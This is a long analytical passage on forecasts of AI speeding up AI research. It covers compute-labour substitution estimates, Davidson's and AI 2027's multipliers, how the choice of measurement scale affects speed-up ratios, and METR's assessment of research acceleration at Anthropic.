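Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a version of this argument in their forecast. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, and people still do it at the old speed, then by Amdahl's law the company can complete experiments at most twice as fast. But if each experiment is ten times as valuable, progress is at least ten times as fast.

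They are right that Amdahl's law limits only how quickly a company can get through a fixed list of steps, not how much it learns from them. Newman replies that choosing experiments is one activity among many, and that brilliance at one won't always make up for slowness at another. Choosing a good experiment, for example, doesn't get the data cleaned. He also expects AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learns to choose them well.

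On that last point, Kokotajlo and Lifland agree with him. Their superhuman coder leaves the choice of experiments mostly to people, so their reply doesn't help much at that stage. The fivefold speed-up they expect from the coder may be too high. Coding would have to make up 81% of the work to produce that speed-up by Amdahl's law alone, without the savings in compute that they also count. Newman points out that engineers spend much of their time on other things, and that making staff five times as productive gives less than five times the progress, because the company has no more chips or data than before.

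Newman's argument conflicts with the definitions of the later milestones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that a superhuman AI researcher is supposed to do the whole job at least as well as the best human, and 30 times faster, so hardly any of the work would stay at human speed. Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. His objection then becomes that the four years of human work Kokotajlo and Lifland allow may be too few, because an AI that can do everything involved in building better AI is much harder to make than one that can do what people usually call research.

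Greenblatt thinks critics should focus on compute. He imagines a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. Assuming that pure mathematics needs no computers, he expects it would progress more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematicians also do many different tasks, so the variety of tasks can't be what holds AI research back, but the need for experiments could be. He guesses that much better choices and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He still thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high, but also that its estimates of how long humans would need are somewhat too long.

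Newman later worked out what gains of this kind would have to look like. In *AI 2027*, research is going about 2,500 times faster by the time superintelligence arrives. *When Decades Become Days* breaks this down into choosing experiments that are 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that might otherwise waste half of them, and running each on a twenty-fifth of the compute:

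10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500

The first three gains multiply to 100 (10 × 5 × 2), which would be enough for a century of progress in a year. Newman thinks any one of the four would be a remarkable achievement.

### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists have a formula for jobs that need two inputs, in which a single number sets how easily one can replace the other:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

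For AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight *a* is the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, *Y* has a ceiling when the elasticity *σ* is below 1. In that case *ρ* is negative, so *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and *Y* can never exceed *a*^(1/*ρ*). With equal weights, *a* is 0.5. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−1), or 2, at an elasticity of 0.5 (*ρ* = −1), and 0.5^(−4), or 16, at an elasticity of 0.8 (*ρ* = −0.25). At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*), and *Y* has no ceiling at this or any higher elasticity.

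The next table gives the speed-up for a workforce 900 times as large (like AI 2027's superhuman researchers), a million times as large (like Aschenbrenner's), and unlimited in size. It assumes equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity | 900 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
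| 0.9 | 16 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

In this model, a century of progress in a year is possible only if the elasticity is above about 0.87. At 0.9 it requires two million times the labour, and at 1 it requires 10,000 times, as it did under the square-root rule (*k* = 0.5) in the last section.

Surveys about modest increases in labour can't show whether the speed-up has a ceiling. The answers in Forethought's interviews, roughly a tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour, fit an elasticity of 0.83 and a cube-root rule equally well. With a million times the labour, the cube-root rule gives a speed-up of 100, while the elasticity of 0.83 gives 24, and no amount of labour would raise that above 32.

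The same problem affects AI 2027's rule that every tenfold cut in compute reduces speed to 40% of its previous level. In the formula, that is an elasticity of 1 with a weight of 0.4 on compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed from the start that the speed-up has no ceiling. An elasticity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.29 would fit the 40% equally well. For researchers working 30 times faster, the speed-up would then be 6.4 instead of 7.8, a small difference, but no amount of extra labour could raise it above 19.

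Choosing better experiments can raise the ceiling. If every experiment becomes ten times as valuable, the effect is the same as having ten times the compute, and a ceiling of 16 becomes 160. So AI systems with good enough research taste could still produce a century of progress in a year, even if labour is a poor substitute for compute.

A ceiling on the pace also stops progress from accelerating for long. Once extra researchers no longer speed up research, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. At an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but the returns to research shrink in proportion to labour's weight. With equal weights, *r* has to be above 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. None of the central estimates in the last section is that high, although several of the ranges extend past 2.

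### What AI companies' budgets show

Economists have mostly estimated this elasticity for factories and other ordinary businesses. Epoch AI applied an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to AI research and concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. It acknowledged knowing of no good estimate for AI research itself.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They reasoned that companies should have shifted heavily towards compute if it can easily replace researchers, and kept the ratio of compute to staff fairly steady if it can't.

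Whitfill and Wu gathered data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI's records, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They found wages for some years in DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones, and filled in the rest from job adverts, salary websites and news reports.

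Their baseline version has two inputs, labour and compute, and gives an elasticity of 2.58. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. An elasticity that high is hard to believe, because it would mean compute is hardly a bottleneck. With equal weights, a million times the labour would make progress about 320,000 times faster on the same chips, before allowing for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

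Their other version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments grow with the models, so the cost of each one has risen faster than wages even though compute has become cheaper. Companies have still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably can't do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments of this size.

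So the same budgets suggest either that compute hardly limits progress or that it limits it completely. Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and methods:

| Version | Labour and compute | Labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

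They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1. With equal weights, that value would cap progress at about 300. The figure of 1.49 is also too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They think the baseline has better data. But if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

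The near-frontier version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which makes a close fit almost automatic. The elasticity then depends only on how staff numbers varied with wages and chip prices.

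Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers also include people who do no research, and the formula doesn't account for differences in researchers' ability. They plan to run randomised trials, which could measure the elasticity directly.

#### An earlier estimate from computer vision

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied how much AI researchers depend on compute, using 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. They estimated each research team's skill from its members' publications and compared the contributions of skill and compute. They concluded that research using deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research.

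This evidence mainly concerns the weight on compute, not the elasticity. Their model of economic growth assumes an elasticity of 1, though they report that their results hold with other values. Even if there is no ceiling on the speed-up, a higher weight on compute means that a century of progress in a year requires more labour. It takes 10,000 times the labour if compute has half the weight, and a million times if compute has two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guessed for OpenAI.

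Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless thought that dependence on compute would help growth, since a country can add computers faster than it can add scientists. They calculated that widespread use of deep learning in research could nearly double the growth of American productivity. In a software intelligence explosion, the same dependence slows progress, because the company adds researchers but not computers.

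### Davidson's case against a hard ceiling

Davidson, whose forecast had assumed an elasticity of 1, discussed the problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings on the speed-up of between 2 and 100 times. Even with a ceiling of 100, AI would need unlimited labour to achieve a century of progress in a year.

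Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The figures also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. And estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. This can take people years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they need experiments to find out which methods work.

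He also argues that labour could in principle replace compute entirely, because enough AI researchers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads. He calls this a toy example, and it is a poor one for a company with a fixed number of chips, because the AI researchers also run on chips and would need far more of them to do the calculations than the experiment itself would.

Davidson's better argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and algorithmic progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given quality with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments on such models even if its total compute stays fixed.

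A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more of them. Because those algorithms improve the company's largest model as well as its small ones, a near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of its compute, say 1%. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over that period, as it should have if such experiments were a bottleneck.

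That record counts against the view that the elasticity is close to zero, but it doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware. Companies kept increasing their training compute during those ten years, and Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that most of the gains came from algorithms that work better at larger scale. It also suggests that small experiments are a less reliable guide to large models, a problem that also came up in Forethought's interviews.

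Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Forethought's discussion gives the example of a company with trillions of superintelligent researchers and no extra chips. The researchers could speed up software progress by shrinking experiments, stopping failures early, optimising every part of the system and thinking of much better ideas. A washing-machine factory would gain nothing comparable from extra workers. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

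This step determines Davidson's range but has the least evidence behind it. He bases it on his thinking and on conversations with AI researchers about separate gains. When AI 2027 multiplied such gains together, it got 417, a figure its own forecasters rejected. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept that the ceiling is low.

His last argument is that the formula may have the wrong form. It assumes that research stalls if either input runs short, but there may be several routes to better AI, and a company only needs one that uses little compute. It might write better programs for models to work with, or have models generate their own training data. This is a good reason to expect some progress to continue without much more compute, but a weaker reason to expect a hundredfold speed-up, because the low-compute route would also have to yield enough progress.

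Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. By Aschenbrenner's measure, that growth would be a decade of progress in a year.

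Whether the formula allows a century of progress in a year depends heavily on the elasticity chosen from his range. With 1,000 times the labour, it gives a speed-up of 10 at the bottom of the range and 32 at the top. With 100,000 times the labour, it gives 20 and 316. At the bottom of the range, the pace can never exceed 32 times today's, however much labour is added. To reach a century in a year, AI systems would also have to make each experiment at least three times as valuable.

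## Is research progress a quantity that can be multiplied?

Growth formulas treat the pace of research as a number that an AI workforce can make 10 or 100 times larger. The linearity objection to speed-up ratios is that research progress may not be a quantity that can be multiplied this way. A day at 20°C, for example, isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same two days are 68 and 50. If research progress is like temperature, "100 times faster" depends on the scale used to measure it.

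The phrase "a hundred years of progress" depends on four assumptions. Progress has to lie along one dimension, so that you can always say which of two amounts is larger. Its units have to add up, so that a hundred years' worth is a hundred times one year's worth. The baseline rate has to be stable, or nobody knows how much progress a year represents. And AI research has to follow a course that human research would also have taken, because otherwise there is no human timeline to compare it with.

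### Progress in which direction?

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that AI researchers may do different work from human researchers, as well as work faster. A company with almost unlimited programmers and no spare chips would pick projects that need a lot of code and few experiments. In an appendix, they tell readers to reduce such differences "to a single dimension for simplicity". This simplification is understandable because a simulation needs a single number, but it assumes that a year of one kind of research can stand in for a year of another.

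AI improves at different speeds on different tasks and measures. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models on METR's time horizons, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was close to the existing trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has since found faster growth on Anthropic's version of that index too, partly by including unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted.

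Even "faster" can refer to the speed of work or to the value produced. METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, with one question about how much faster they worked and three about how much more value they produced. Someone who uses AI to finish a low-priority job in a tenth of the time works much faster on that job but produces little extra value.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a further problem that arises even with a single algorithm. You can measure an improvement "down", by asking how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match the AI of 2015, or "up", by asking how much more compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match the AI of 2025. The second figure may be far larger, or even infinite if the 2015 algorithm could never match the newer AI. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, who they think could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the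 best chess programs.

Davidson doubled his estimate of the returns to research to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. Their assumptions imply an *r* of about 4, while Davidson's latest estimate was 1.2. So the two sides disagree about how explosive AI research will be partly because they measure research progress differently.

A defender can avoid some of these problems by choosing milestones that cover a whole job. If a later system is better than an earlier one at every part of AI research, it is ahead however you weight the parts. This comparison ranks the two systems but doesn't measure how far ahead the later one is.

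### Units that add up

Most AI tests can't supply a unit of progress because they don't stay useful for long enough. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly everything right on a test, so researchers write a harder one. Scores on the new test aren't on the same scale as scores on the old one.

METR's time horizons avoid this because they measure every task by the time it takes a person. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) calculates that GPT-5's tasks were 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's, since GPT-2 could do tasks that take programmers about two seconds and GPT-5 could do tasks that take three hours. Lee's inverted commas are needed because difficulty may not add up the way hours do. A programmer who does 5,400 two-second tasks in a row has worked for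 three hours without doing anything that resembles a three-hour task, and no number of copies of GPT-2 could do a three-hour task together.

### One year on four scales

Suppose the length of task an AI can complete rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year. It had previously been doubling every 7 months, and at that pace it would have reached only about 3.3 hours (2^(12/7)). How much faster was progress than before?

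| What you count | Gain during the year | Gain on the old trend | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces a person must split a 16-hour job into | 15 fewer | 11.1 fewer | 1.3 |
| Doublings of task length | 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Hours | 15 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Hours squared | 255 | 9.8 | 26 |

All four rows describe the same AI in the same year. The top row might interest a manager who pays people to divide up the work. The bottom row would make sense if a task's difficulty depended on how many pairs of steps could interfere with each other. The systems rank in the same order in every row, but the acceleration ranges from about a third to 26-fold.

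Doublings are a better unit than hours for spotting a change in the trend. The old trend gains 2.3 hours in the first year and 7.5 in the second, so progress measured in hours seems to get 3.3 times faster every year even if nothing about the research has changed. Measured in doublings, the old trend has a constant pace, so a ratio above 1 means that something did change. But that doesn't make each doubling an equal amount of research, or equally useful.

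Kokotajlo and Lifland ran into the same difficulty. They considered adjusting their multiplier for discoveries getting harder over time, but decided against it, partly because the most obvious adjustments depend heavily on whether you take the logarithm of what you are measuring.

### Comparing dates instead

The best defence of speed-up ratios is that they don't need a unit of progress. You can compare how long it took to reach a milestone with AI to how long humans alone would have taken. In the example, getting from 1 hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, which would have taken 28 months at the old pace. With AI it took 12 months, so the time ratio is 28 ÷ 12, or about 2.3.

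Changing the scale doesn't affect this answer. The old trend reaches a given level on the same day whether that level is recorded as 16 hours, 256 squared hours or one whole job. Any scale that keeps the systems in the same order gives the same date, and years can be added. "A century in a year" then means only that AI reaches in one year the point humans would have reached in a hundred. This holds even if humans would have made most of their discoveries in the first decade.

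Kokotajlo and Lifland define their multiplier in this way, so the linearity objection mostly doesn't apply to their definition. It does apply to people who convert a faster-rising score into years. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and described this as "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". The two statements match only if the scores would otherwise have kept rising in a straight line.

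#### Nobody sees the human-only course

The 28 months in the example are also a forecast. Nobody ran a second company without AI and waited for it to catch up.

Calculating the time ratio requires extending the old trend, and the result again depends on the choice of scale. In the year before the example begins, a 7-month doubling time would have taken the AI from about 18 minutes to 1 hour. If the doublings continue, humans need 28 months to reach 16 hours. If humans instead keep adding 0.7 hours a year, they need almost 22 years, and the time ratio is 22 instead of 2.3. With several years of data showing steady doublings, the first assumption is much better. For a milestone far beyond the data, no such record shows whether the trend would stay straight on a logarithmic scale or a linear one.

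The answer also depends on the baseline years. The online post *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. At the faster rate, going from 1 hour to 16 would have taken just over 14 months, which lowers the ratio in the example to 1.2. The post predicts that the faster pace will be temporary. METR's concern about its work on Anthropic is instead that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports.

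It can even be hard to tell which milestone an AI has reached. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, or 26 months of progress if the doubling time is 7 months. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Reaching one milestone early may not help predict when the next will arrive, either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered whether Mythos might represent "6 months of progress in 2". But he also suggested that the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. In the second case, the company would have brought forward some of its future progress and couldn't keep up the pace, so its time ratio would be high for this milestone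 and lower for the next.

These problems get worse the further ahead you forecast. To estimate where human researchers would be in 28 months, you only have to assume that a trend several years long will last a little longer, but for a century you have to know which methods they would try after the present ones stop working and how long they would be stuck in between. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the last step to superintelligence, 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human research, fairly reflects how little anyone knows about this. The time ratio is well defined for a milestone a hundred years of human research away, but there's very little evidence about its value.

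### Discoveries humans would never make

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation never could, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. Taken literally, the multiplier for these discoveries would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading a very large multiplier, such as 1,000,000, as a loose average. It might be 1,000 in some fields, much higher in others and infinite in the rest, "averaging out" to a million.

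No ordinary average works like this. If one field has an infinite multiplier, so does the average, however many other fields there are.

You can get a finite answer by averaging the AI's time per year of human research across fields. In a field with a multiplier of 1,000, that time is a thousandth of a year. In a field where humans would never succeed, the multiplier is infinite and the time is zero. If these are the only two kinds of field, the average is a millionth of a year only when 99.9% of fields are of the second kind. A multiplier of a million would then mainly measure how much of science is beyond humans, and almost nothing about speed. It would also change if you divided science into fields differently.

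A median is more sensible. It is the time humans would have needed to make the middle discovery, when the discoveries are ranked by that time. It is finite as long as humans would eventually have made more than half of them. But someone still has to decide what counts as one discovery, which is the problem of units again.

The forecast divides human years by the multiplier. For a discovery that humans would never make, both are infinite, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. A forecaster would instead have to estimate directly how long an AI system would need to make the discovery. It would be clearer to give a lower limit, such as "more than 1,000 human years", and say separately how many discoveries humans might never make.

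The damage to their forecast is limited, because they use multipliers between 5 and 2,000 for the take-off itself. It's also easy to exaggerate how often "never" applies to AI research. Researchers don't have to be as clever as the system they are trying to make. People who played chess worse than Carlsen built programs that play better than he ever will. Humans without AI assistants might therefore reach superintelligence slowly, building many machines they couldn't match themselves along the way. But nobody knows whether they would, and calculating a time ratio for that milestone requires knowing.

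### Thorstad on growth in intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader case against assuming that a quantity will keep multiplying. He disputes the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he objects to the claim about how it would grow from there.

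He first distinguishes absolute from relative growth. Going from 1 unit to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is an acceleration in absolute terms but steady growth in relative terms. Steady relative growth may be too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. So people who expect an explosion usually assume growth faster than steady relative growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

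Growth like that also has to last, and Thorstad warns that it may not, using population forecasts as an example. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first four are that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up everything else, and hardware faces physical limits (the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom). The fifth bears most directly on multiplication. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, researchers found that exponential growth in computing power had brought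 only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

The question is fair, but the evidence from games has the same weakness as the ratios he criticises. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher than their opponent is expected to score ten times as much. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on which of the two you plot.

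Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and says nobody has offered a plausible one. The time horizons METR published the following year are a candidate. By Ho and Whitfill's estimates, OpenAI's effective compute was growing about 11-fold a year, so the recent tenfold growth in task length is nearly in proportion. Thorstad could rightly reply that the length of a programming task isn't intelligence, but the same is true of a chess rating.

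#### Two arguments he rejects

Chalmers claimed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small gap in intelligence between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer where the average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

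Bostrom models the speed at which intelligence grows as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. He supposes that AI has been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that each further unit takes less effort as the systems improve. If the systems then start supplying the effort themselves, growth becomes explosive.

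Thorstad rejects both parts of the supposition. Doubling the transistors doesn't double the intelligence, and effort wasn't constant, since chip research rose 18-fold.

Whether recalcitrance falls depends partly on the units used to measure progress. If constant effort doubles capacity every 18 months, each additional unit takes less effort, but each doubling takes the same amount. Bostrom derives an explosion either way, assuming that a system with twice the capacity can do twice as much research. His whole argument depends on that assumption, and he had almost no evidence for it.

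#### Do later forecasts need intelligence to multiply?

Defenders can answer that they only need research labour to multiply. If AI systems no smarter than today's best researchers become a thousand times more numerous, research labour grows a thousandfold, and defenders don't have to define "a thousand times more intelligent". Models that multiply labour in this way also include diminishing returns and try to estimate them from data, which Thorstad's two main targets did not do. Some defenders also dispute that accelerating growth is extraordinary, because the world economy's growth has itself accelerated over thousands of years.

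I. J. Good's successors have therefore met part of Thorstad's challenge. But the longer the forecast, the harder it is to meet his demand for evidence that rapid growth will last. Evidence about the next few doublings of software efficiency is local, like Chalmers's example of Turing, though there is much more of it.

### Can one researcher be ten times better than another?

Forecasts based on labour still need to measure skill if the AI systems become better researchers than people. Kokotajlo and Lifland's later multipliers depend on surveys comparing the best researchers with the median, and on extending that ratio beyond the human range. A critic could say that research skill can be ranked but not measured in ratios. Most people in a laboratory can name its best researcher, but it might be meaningless to call that person ten times better than a colleague.

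Kokotajlo and Lifland have a reasonable reply, because they define skill by its results. By their definition, a researcher with ten times better taste needs a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress. Compute has a true zero, so a tenth of it is a meaningful amount. In principle, a company could test the claim by giving two teams the same goal and comparing how much compute they used.

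The ratio works for goals both teams can reach, but it may differ for every goal, and there's no reason it should stay the same for harder ones. Someone who needs half the experiments to tune a training run may have no advantage in inventing a new kind of model. Kokotajlo and Lifland are free to define a superintelligent researcher as two more jumps above the best human, but their assumption that each jump multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor of 3.25 is a guess about research that nobody has done.

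### False precision and useful roughness

Precise numbers may make guesses like these look better founded than they are. Nathan Witkin makes this criticism of METR's time horizons in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He concludes that flawed research can win over experts if it gives "a sheen of rigor" to something they already believe. The criticism applies more strongly to AI 2027's multiplier of 25, which is based on a Slack poll, input from eight friends and some brainstorming, whereas METR at least timed people doing tasks.

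Kokotajlo and Lifland don't hide this. They call their multipliers guesses and give wide ranges, and critics can check their explicit numbers, as they can with Davidson's model. But people repeat the figure of 25 without its range. The range also covers only uncertainty about the inputs, so it doesn't measure how wrong the answer might be if progress doesn't lie along a single dimension.

A rough ratio can still be useful for planning. Suppose a safety review takes six months. With a speed-up ratio of 2, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace during the review, and with a ratio of 10, it would make five years' worth. At 10, the finished review would describe a system that was badly out of date. A ratio of 100 would mean 50 years' worth of progress, but the plan would already have failed at 10. The planner therefore needs to know whether the ratio is closer to 2 or to 10,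 but can ignore the difference between ratios of 50 and 100.

This is more or less how AI companies and their evaluators use such figures. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that AI developers have identified the compression of years of progress into months as something to monitor and prepare for. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

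Planners would often do better to forecast calendar time directly. A government that takes 18 months to pass a law needs to know what AI will be able to do in 18 months, not how long humans would have taken to make the same progress. The ratio is useful mainly because people have some sense of how much a field changes in ten years.

Rough numbers are less adequate when a rule depends on them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. A company that writes a rule like this has to choose the measure and the baseline in advance. If the rule took effect when progress doubled in speed, the AI that went from 1 hour to 16 would trigger it on three of the four scales but not on the fourth.

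## What speed-up has been measured so far?

Until late 2026, nearly everything the public knew about how much AI speeds up AI research came from the companies doing it. Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal records, and a small METR team worked there from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and whether AI was the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and an answer that can be checked.

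### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's list of what it could see, which Zvi quotes, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

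The main published number comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The measured speed-up depends heavily on three unreleased Anthropic models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi points out that from the public models alone, you could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but the three internal models make that hard to maintain. According to Infobae, they also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

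The 1.9 is a rate ratio that compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a company that has no AI. It therefore leaves out any help Anthropic's engineers were already getting from Claude in 2024 and 2025, and it includes any speed-up from other causes.

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Other ways give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The result is more robust than that range suggests. METR tried different statistical methods, swapped benchmarks and left out particular models, and almost every version gave an estimate of around two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours.

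METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence other than the scores and is less precise. The team wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or to 3. A speed-up of 1.3 would mean Anthropic made about 16 months of progress in the past year, and a speed-up of 3 would mean it made three years of progress. Some team members disagreed with each other about what the evidence meant.

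METR had reasons to expect a lower number. AI progress depends on growing compute, and ideas get harder to find, so doubling the pace should require a remarkable increase in something else. METR is confident that the obvious candidate, faster growth in training compute, isn't the explanation. Anthropic's training compute has kept growing, but the growth hasn't sped up in a way that could explain the change.

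### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the baseline period. This figure is closer than 1.9 to what forecasters mean by a speed-up ratio, although the baseline still includes some help from AI.

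The published case for the 80% rests partly on timing. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around the time Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but wouldn't explain why it has lasted.

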